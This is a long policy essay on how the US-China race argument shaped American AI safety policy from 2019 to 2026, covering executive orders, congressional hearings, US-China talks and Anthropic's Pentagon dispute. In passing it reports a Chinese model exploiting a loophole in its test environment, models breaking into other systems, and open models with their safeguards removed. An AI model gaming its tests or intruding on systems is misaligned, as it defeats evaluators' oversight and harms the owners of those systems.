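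Accounts also disagree about who said the order was "just something doomers wanted". Axios attributes the remark to an unnamed source, while Lennett attributes it to Sacks. There is also a less dignified explanation for the episode. Politico reported that several of the chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the photograph. One government official told Axios that the reason might be "CEOs, or egos in general".

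Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with winning the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models. It also says that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause on licensing. The May draft, which Trump postponed signing, already had all of these except the shorter window. Sacks may have won the others earlier, but he can't have won them by getting Trump to postpone. Axios says the postponed version had "stricter requirements", though neither version required anything of developers.

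The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary reviews, while Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that were also developing advanced models. Some industry officials wanted the window cut to 14 days. One technology industry source told Axios that a company that gave the government a model for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied countries for their own safety tests.

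### What stopped the order, and for how long

The order appears to have reached the president because of the misuse argument and stalled there because of the China-race argument. The first claim is well supported, since officials were reacting to Mythos and meant to protect banks, hospitals and utilities from hackers of any nationality.

According to Politico, Sacks gave Trump three reasons for delay: the companies were already cooperating, a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, and a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Only the second concerns China. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Trump may have cited China in public to justify something he wanted to do anyway.

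The signing is also hard to explain if the China argument was decisive. Trump signed nearly the same text twelve days after he postponed the order. The only change that could have affected the race was 60 fewer days of early access, in a programme that no company had to join. The argument delayed the order and possibly helped shorten the early-access period. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had won the battle of delaying the order but "lost the war".

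The China argument may have had more effect earlier, when officials were deciding what to propose. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop said that the administration's early hostility to guardrails had left it in a difficult position, because it now wanted to test models and had no word for that except "guardrails". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the signing the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. An administration that talks like this is unlikely to propose compulsory tests, even if nobody calls the president to argue against them.

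Opponents of the draft had a reasonable case that didn't depend on China. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that a 90-day wait hurts a company whose competitors don't wait, and that choosing trusted partners with a secret test would let officials favour some companies over others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of new technology, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so the testers might have had to examine several at once. Adam Thierer, who later criticised the AI Kill Switch Act, thought even the signed version would give officials new ways to control the industry.

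### Could safety rules lose the race?

The most important objection is that rules slow American companies down, and this can partly be checked by calculation. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how much difference the proposed safety laws would make. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race, and started from his figure of a tenfold American lead in computing power.

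He then added up what the laws would cost. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York mostly asked the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with attacks that would kill many people. He estimated that two nonprofits already ran similar tests on about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected the next big model, GPT-6, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking, which he thought advocates would ask for next. With a total burden of 2%, a country that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about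 9.8 times as large.

If the tenfold lead is worth one to two years, as Alexander thought, and each proportional increase in computing power is worth the same amount of time, his figures can be turned into days:

| Rules add to training costs | Advantage that remains | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 20% | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |

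So even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would use up only a small part of the lead. But the estimate is less secure than this suggests, because the training cost was a forecast, and a high one. If a run cost $1 billion instead, the same $25 million of testing would be 2.5% of it, not counting any delay. He also writes as a member of the safety movement.

A more serious problem is that he was estimating the cost of disclosure and testing, while the dispute in May 2026 was over delaying releases. American models were only six or seven months ahead. A 90-day delay before release is nearly half of that lead, and a 30-day delay is about a sixth. This would be a strong argument against the May draft if a company had to stop work while officials tested its model, but it could keep training the next one. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from the new model's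 outputs. The company would mainly lose sales and what it learns from users, and both losses could be considerable if its American competitors didn't take part.

Alexander thought chip exports mattered much more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of the better chips then under discussion, the advantage would fall to about twofold. A safety rule that reduces a tenfold advantage to 9.8 is trivial by comparison, yet Sacks fought safety rules by citing the race with China while he worked to loosen the export controls.

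Sacks answers the charge of inconsistency by defining winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He thinks it is better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to have a reason to make their own, so by that definition selling chips to China is part of winning. But the same definition makes a short delay before a model's release matter less, because a country doesn't lose a worldwide market for chips and software in 30 days.

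Alexander conceded that some regulation could help China. He thought China hoped to win by putting AI to use in factories, drones and public services faster than Americans did. A law like Colorado's, which makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, might slow American adoption in a way that testing a few large models wouldn't. He also thought safety rules might help America in the race. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Chinese spies are among the likely thieves.

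In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if the lead it produces will last, if rules seriously slow innovation, and if going faster without them makes the country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

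Abiri argues that America's lead is too short-lived for deregulation to preserve. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Alexander believes the lead is too large for safety rules to erase. Both can be right, because Alexander is measuring computing power and Abiri is measuring the scores of finished models, which Chinese companies can raise by copying. Abiri's point also weakens the safety case for seeking a lead, since a lead that vanishes within months gives developers little time to be careful.

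On the second assumption, he says that good rules often speed up innovation, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is too strong. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. That supports the claim, which Alexander also makes, that safety rules needn't cost much, but it doesn't show that they make an industry faster.

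His third argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Without rules, he writes, hostile states and criminals get better tools for attacking the United States, first for cyberattacks and disinformation and later for biological weapons, and in the long run companies may release systems that nobody can control. The postponed order, for example, would have let American banks and utilities use the most capable models to find flaws in their own systems before hackers, some of whom work for the Chinese government, could use similar models to attack them.

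## What policymakers came to believe the risk is

Between 2019 and 2026, the danger that officials named in public depended a good deal on where they worked. Commissions and committees responsible for China or defence usually named losing to China. A few members of Congress began to name loss of control over AI in 2025, and by November 2026 the Trump administration was discussing AI accidents with Beijing while still insisting on American leadership. Public statements don't reveal whether an official believes that America is in a race with China or merely finds the idea useful.

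### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The boldest official version of the China-race argument came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for whatever those companies needed. That rating system rests on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used a year earlier to make developers report their safety tests. Officials could therefore use the same law to restrain AI companies or speed them up, depending on what they feared.

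One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Trump later made him an under secretary of state.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The commissioners also made basic mistakes, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calling OpenAI a model. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of thinking and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. The inconsistent definition is the most serious of these mistakes, because a government ought to know what it is trying to build before it starts a Manhattan Project.

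Lovely then looked at China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It aimed for an industry worth one trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion in current money. Market forecasters already expected the Chinese industry to reach $155 billion by 2030. He concluded that Beijing had ordinary industrial ambitions and no evident plan to build a machine that would upend the balance of power.

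One reader who shared Lovely's fear of a race still thought his criticism was badly flawed. The reader argued that a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that someone who muddles product names can still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that he had also cited newer evidence, including a party document from July 2024 that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely added that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

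The reader was right about the 2017 plan, and Lovely's last inference is weak. The commissioners mentioned AGI so rarely that they probably hadn't looked very hard for a Chinese race to build it, so their failure to find one is little evidence that there wasn't one. But Lovely didn't need to prove that China wasn't racing, because the commissioners were the ones asking for a wartime programme and had to show that China had one.

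### What officials said from 2025

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance about a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues. In one of its endings, a race with China leads to AI killing everybody. Vance had read the scenario and took the loss-of-control argument seriously. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

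Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan. The introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and goes on to say that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a race for customers and influence more than a race to AGI, and it is close to David Sacks's idea of winning. The plan also tells officials to counter China's influence in international bodies and to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

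Vance and the planners therefore both worried about losing to China, but they meant different things by losing. A 30-day safety test is much harder to accept for someone who thinks whoever builds AGI first will rule the world than for someone who fears losing customers.

Views varied more in Congress than in the administration. On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who went to China the following spring to discuss loss of control. Beall told the committee that the United States should win the commercial and military race with China, but that a separate race to superintelligence would have no national winner if nobody could control the result.

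Some members took up the point. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system that then acted on its own. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release AI from any country before knowing it was safe, and that he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also sat on the committee, and a year later he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu.

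This hearing is some of the best evidence that a national security setting can help advocates talk about loss of control. The members had come to hear about China, and a witness with defence credentials told them about this danger too. But asking a witness a question commits a member to very little, and Moran may have learned about the subject elsewhere.

*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that China was "front and centre" in the Senate Banking Committee's discussion on June 11, 2026, and that both parties wanted to keep the American lead. Tim Scott, the chairman, said the country must not let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge. Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future, and that the leader in AI would "command the high ground in military power".

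Nine days earlier, Trump had signed the order on voluntary testing, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed his officials that spring. Scott mentioned cybersecurity, but China was still the main concern. One reason is that the committee oversees export controls, so its members have a good deal of power over which chips China can buy and much less over what happens inside American AI companies.

### Two studies of official language

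Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same pattern in their 25 American texts. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and compared the labels' shares of each document. In the 2019 interim report of NSCAI, the national security commission on AI, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the labels and "regulation" 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. "Militarization" reached 43.7% in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. They also counted 696 references to China in the NSCAI report.

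They suggest two explanations. Security bodies may describe AI as a threat because their job is to deal with threats, or the language may depend on who is president, since most of the documents that stress threats come from Trump's first term and most of those that stress risks come from Biden's. They consider the second explanation unproven, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI reads much like a Biden document. The first also fits the hearings of 2025 and 2026. If it is right, an advocate who raises a worry about AI with a defence committee should expect the members to treat it as a worry about an enemy.

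Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't think this always does harm. A government that fears AI-made bioweapons may require safeguards that also protect other countries. They expect harm when a government cares more about beating its rivals than about the technology's dangers. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study, so they aren't neutral about how governments should treat such dangers.

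Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a preprint, asked what governments mean by "safety". They collected official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved along each text with a window 15 words wide and recorded which terms appeared in the window together. The researchers then scored each pair of terms with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

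NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. Two terms score 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

| Texts | Terms closest to "safety" | How the researchers interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32) | AI is a product that officials certify |
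| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | AI is a system that engineers make dependable |
| China | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | AI is infrastructure that mustn't disturb social order |

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the Chinese texts, it linked technical terms such as "model" and "data" with terms for society and government. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things, and that this would obstruct cooperation even if all three sincerely wanted it.

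The 20 terms closest to "safety" in the American texts don't include China or any word for an adversary. Officials writing rules about AI therefore seem to have had technical failures and harm to the public in mind. But Biden's order is the only American text that Guo and Zhang name, so this is weak evidence about the Trump administration.

The American result is also fragile. The claim that Americans think of safety as an engineering property rests heavily on "robustness" and "reliability", and each word apparently occurs only once in the American text left after cleaning. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and the researchers counted exactly 15 windows for each of these two. "Harm" occurs more than 40 times, and its score is only 0.18.

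Both studies are about documents, which are an imperfect guide to belief because staff draft them to suit an agency's legal powers. An experiment would be more direct. Researchers could describe the same testing rule to congressional staff, give some a reason based on China and others a reason based on loss of control, and see which group supported it more.

### How well the belief fitted China

China certainly competes with the United States in AI, but the evidence that its government is racing to build AGI is much weaker, at least in its published policies.

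In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, launched the AI+ Initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services. It set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also stressed applying AI throughout the economy. They also called for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, which a country could use to build AGI.

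In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues from policies like these that the two countries want different things. He spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies. He compares the situation to the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his view, the United States is hunting superintelligence alone while China collects the hares by putting cheap models to work in factories and in developing countries.

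The comparison assumes that neither country can build superintelligence without the other's help, and he doesn't show this. If one country could build it alone, a Chinese preference for smaller, surer gains wouldn't make the American effort pointless, but it would give the Americans less reason to hurry.

Graylin also points out that China's government made its companies ask permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington had agreed to sell them. A government desperate to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do that. But Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which would leave it less exposed to American pressure.

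China's leaders have also begun to write about loss of control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column by Thorbecke, describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which China released in September 2026 in English as well as Chinese. The framework warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether it could escape human control. Xi Jinping has said, including to Trump, that AI must stay under human control.

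The same column also contains contrary signs. Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and treated calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. It had some reason to, since Amodei had asked companies to slow down and called for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too.

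In 2025 Tokuda raised the danger of a Chinese AI accident that harms Americans, and such an accident may not be far off. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to the American firm Frontier Security. She also cites Qian's argument that China has gone further with self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. An American official who asks only which country is ahead will miss the danger of an accident.

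### Trump, Xi and the talks of autumn 2026

Trump had postponed his order on testing in May 2026 to protect the American lead, and at his September summit with Xi in Washington he gave the same reason for his reluctance to add guardrails. The two governments still discussed AI risks that month, as Biden's officials had done with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. The September dialogue was their first on AI within the regular trade talks and took place during a round of negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the dialogue.

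At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in the autumn and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". Guo and Zhang had called it "operationally impossible" to coordinate such different systems by technical adjustment alone. A shared channel is an easy test of that claim, and agreeing on what counts as an incident will be harder. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Thorbecke recalls that the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line during the 2023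 spy balloon crisis, and Beijing declined the call.

On November 10, Bessent set out larger aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would have Washington helping China to test its models more safely, which makes sense for an official who thinks a Chinese accident could reach America but not for one who sees AI only as a contest.

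Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department released its rule on overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the rule, but the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

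The most concrete result came from Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower principle, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The 2026 understanding covers far more situations, but it is harder to hold either leader to it.

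Trump's own remarks that week were mixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and promised to block "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). On the same day Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules in one case and international ones in the other.

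Bessent was more consistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his argument that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He worried about misuse and wanted to prevent it by winning the competition, which he didn't think the agreement on military AI would affect. This is roughly the combination Brundage and Werner had recommended, but without limits on what either country may build.

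Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks. If so, supporters of that lead can claim some credit for the talks, because a president who felt behind might have refused them. Chan also thought anything like an arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The governments had set the next session of the dialogue for November 27, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

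### What advocates added

American officials saw China as a rival before CSET existed, so advocates did not give them that idea. NSCAI, which referred to China 696 times, had only one member from the advocates' world. Officials would very probably have talked about beating China even if no advocate had mentioned it.

The advocates' clearest contribution was to make the rivalry with China more specific. Ben Buchanan's group responded to a general fear of the country with a particular policy, the chip controls.

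It is harder to say who persuaded officials that the prize was AGI. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a national AGI project five months before the commission called for its Manhattan Project. The commissioners may have got the idea from him, but they could also have got it from industry, since Sam Altman had warned officials in 2017 of a Chinese AGI project.

Of policymakers' beliefs about the risk, the fear of losing control of AI owes the most to advocates. Members of the China committee would probably have heard much less about it without Beall and Clark. But the advocates' success may have had an unwelcome effect. An official who becomes convinced that AI will soon be immensely powerful, but not that it will be hard to control, has more reason to want the United States to build it before China does. Advocates can have this effect even if they never mention China. Vance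 seems to have partly accepted both claims, and still returned to the subject of China.

By late 2026 some people who had once stressed winning the AI race were stressing keeping control of AI. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in January 2025 that America must win the AI war, had since become Meta's chief AI officer. On November 22 he published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

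## What it cost in credibility and in allies

AI safety advocates need people to believe their warnings, and they need allies who bring votes or expertise. Critics say the security argument damaged both their credibility and their alliances. Many people have distrusted the advocates or refused to work with them, but it is much harder to show that they did so because of anything the advocates said about China.

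### The charge of self-interest

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings, including that the three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would turn Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner. Open Philanthropy also had ties to those companies. It had once given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Transformer.

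A week after the Politico story, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. In December, Politico reported on RAND's part in Biden's order on AI. Biden had signed the order in the same month that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million.

The policies don't fit the accusation very well, though the timing looks bad. Blumenthal, who had a former OpenAI employee on his staff, proposed that the government license developers like OpenAI. Biden's order made the largest developers report to the government, and its threshold was too high to burden small ones. Licensing can protect established firms by keeping newcomers out, so a suspicious reader could still think it would benefit OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for it. The sums were also modest by Washington's standards.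 The first cohort of fellows cost less than $3 million, while Lazzaro puts the 2022 federal lobbying of five big technology companies at nearly $69 million.

The reports did most damage to the fellows' reputation for neutrality, which was much of their value to a busy office. People distrusted the advocates because of who paid them, not because of anything to do with China.

David Sacks made the opposite complaint in October 2025. After Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming, Sacks replied on social media that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups. The critics of 2023 had also suspected self-interest, but they feared that safety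 talk would spare the companies from rules, whereas Sacks thought it was producing too many.

Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. He also said that his company had stopped selling to Chinese-controlled firms and that exporting chips to China was the greater threat to American leadership. Sacks wanted to sell the chips, so this argument was unlikely to persuade him.

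In 2025 Leicht offered an explanation for why Sacks attacked safety advocates more than people who were openly hostile to technology. He gave some weight to the advocates' own mistakes and to old quarrels in Silicon Valley, but thought the neglected reason was that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". He thought powerful Republicans would have turned on Sacks if he had dismissed worries about jobs or children in the same way. Leicht also described the national security community as "atrophied" and far out of favour with the administration. If he was right, years of security arguments had won the advocates few Republican allies who could help when Sacks attacked.

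The charge returned in November 2026, when OpenAI reportedly backed the push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warning against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies wanted a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. A September Mozilla report put the best open models only about four months behind the best closed American ones.

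The China argument is central to this version of the charge. A chip restriction handicaps OpenAI's Chinese competitors whatever OpenAI's reasons for supporting it. Von Thun and Loke both accepted that the companies' fears about safety were real, and a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Support for chip controls is the weakest evidence of sincerity, because safety and commercial advantage both favor them. The disclosures of 2026 are better evidence, because a company gains little by announcing that its own models have broken into other people's systems.

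### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tested the value of its national security record in February 2026. Less than three months earlier, Chhabra, its head of national security, had testified to senators about countering China. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed the rest of the record: his company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had campaigned for chip controls. He wrote that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

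Amodei was writing because negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million had broken down. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough for them. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and would not let a supplier decide how it used a tool. According to Amodei, officials threatened to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might let an enemy sabotage military systems, and to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. He pointed out that officials were treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

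On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Within hours OpenAI, which had used the China argument at least as freely, announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to WKNO's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The formal letter arrived on March 4. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced.

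The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes an internal Pentagon memorandum that raised the company's risk level because it had talked to the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin concluded the government was punishing criticism and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for doing so.

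Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. This statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the statute in the California case requires an "adversary". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. It didn't require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the statute did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also held that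 the order followed from a refused contract term and had no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy on safety.

Anthropic is challenging that ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in mid-November that contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk.

Anthropic's hawkish record didn't stop officials from giving it a label they had never before applied to an American company. Neither court traced the dispute to the company's views on China. The record may have made it harder to portray Anthropic as a saboteur, but in Washington that didn't matter. Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company. Officials kept talking to Anthropic because its models were useful, and they might have treated a dovish company with the same models the same way.

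The security argument may even have helped cause the dispute. Anthropic had told the government that AI would determine which countries were powerful. A defence secretary who believes that has a strong reason not to let a private company decide how the armed forces use AI.

The refusal gave Anthropic an answer to the charge of capture, since a company that only wanted government favours would have signed. But analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai say that the two limits are part of the company's brand, and that it repeats them in public while building close ties with the military.

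### Ethics researchers, civil-rights groups and unions

Civil-rights groups and AI ethics researchers study present harms from AI, such as discrimination and surveillance. They could have offered AI safety advocates a record of holding companies to account and good relations with Democrats. Many of them had broken with the advocates before the advocates began making arguments about China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research the letter had cited, replied that it focused on imaginary risks and ignored the harms companies were already causing. They objected to the advocates' priorities and philosophy.

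The China argument gave critics of the AI industry another reason to distrust safety advocates. The AI Now Institute calls the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it lets them present any demand for accountability as harm to the nation. It says industry used this argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. To illustrate the new mood in Silicon Valley, it cites Amodei's warning about authoritarian governments and Andreessen Horowitz's patriotic investment programme in the same sentence. It treats Amodei and Andreessen as making the same argument, although they disagree about nearly every safety rule.

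The Pentagon dispute gave Anthropic and civil-liberties groups a common interest in limiting surveillance, but that interest came from opposing the defence department rather than from years of appealing to it.

Unions have millions of members and allies in both parties. They mostly care about jobs, pay and who decides how employers use AI, so a warning about extinction isn't an obvious way to reach them. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, said in 2025 that the country didn't have to choose between competing abroad and respecting workers' rights. She was answering the technology industry, but AI safety advocates who say America must stay ahead invite the same reply.

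Unions have still worked alongside safety advocates. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024, and the Teamsters opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The unions had their own reasons both times, and advocates' views on chips don't seem to have deterred them.

### Open-source developers

Developers who publish their models could have offered advocates independent scrutiny, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model without its maker's permission. In a 2023 statement that Mozilla organised, many developers and researchers called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI's dangers.

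The misuse argument did more than the China argument to drive open-source developers away. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can remove its safeguards against dangerous requests. Tom's Hardware describes such "abliterated" models, which circulate freely on sites such as Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, doubted that security research justifies removing the safeguards. Anyone who takes bioweapons seriously therefore has to consider limits on publishing the most capable models. Many open-source developers opposed SB 1047 because they feared liability for what others did with their work.

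By 2026 the China argument had made this worse, because many of the best open models were Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware, Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about these models. Loke complained that influential people had set out to "paint open models in a very bad light". Restrictions aimed at China would also affect many others, since the Trivium China Podcast says about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones. An American developer who adapts a Chinese model therefore has reason to see the advocates and the large closed companies as one lobby.

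### The populist right and the China hawks

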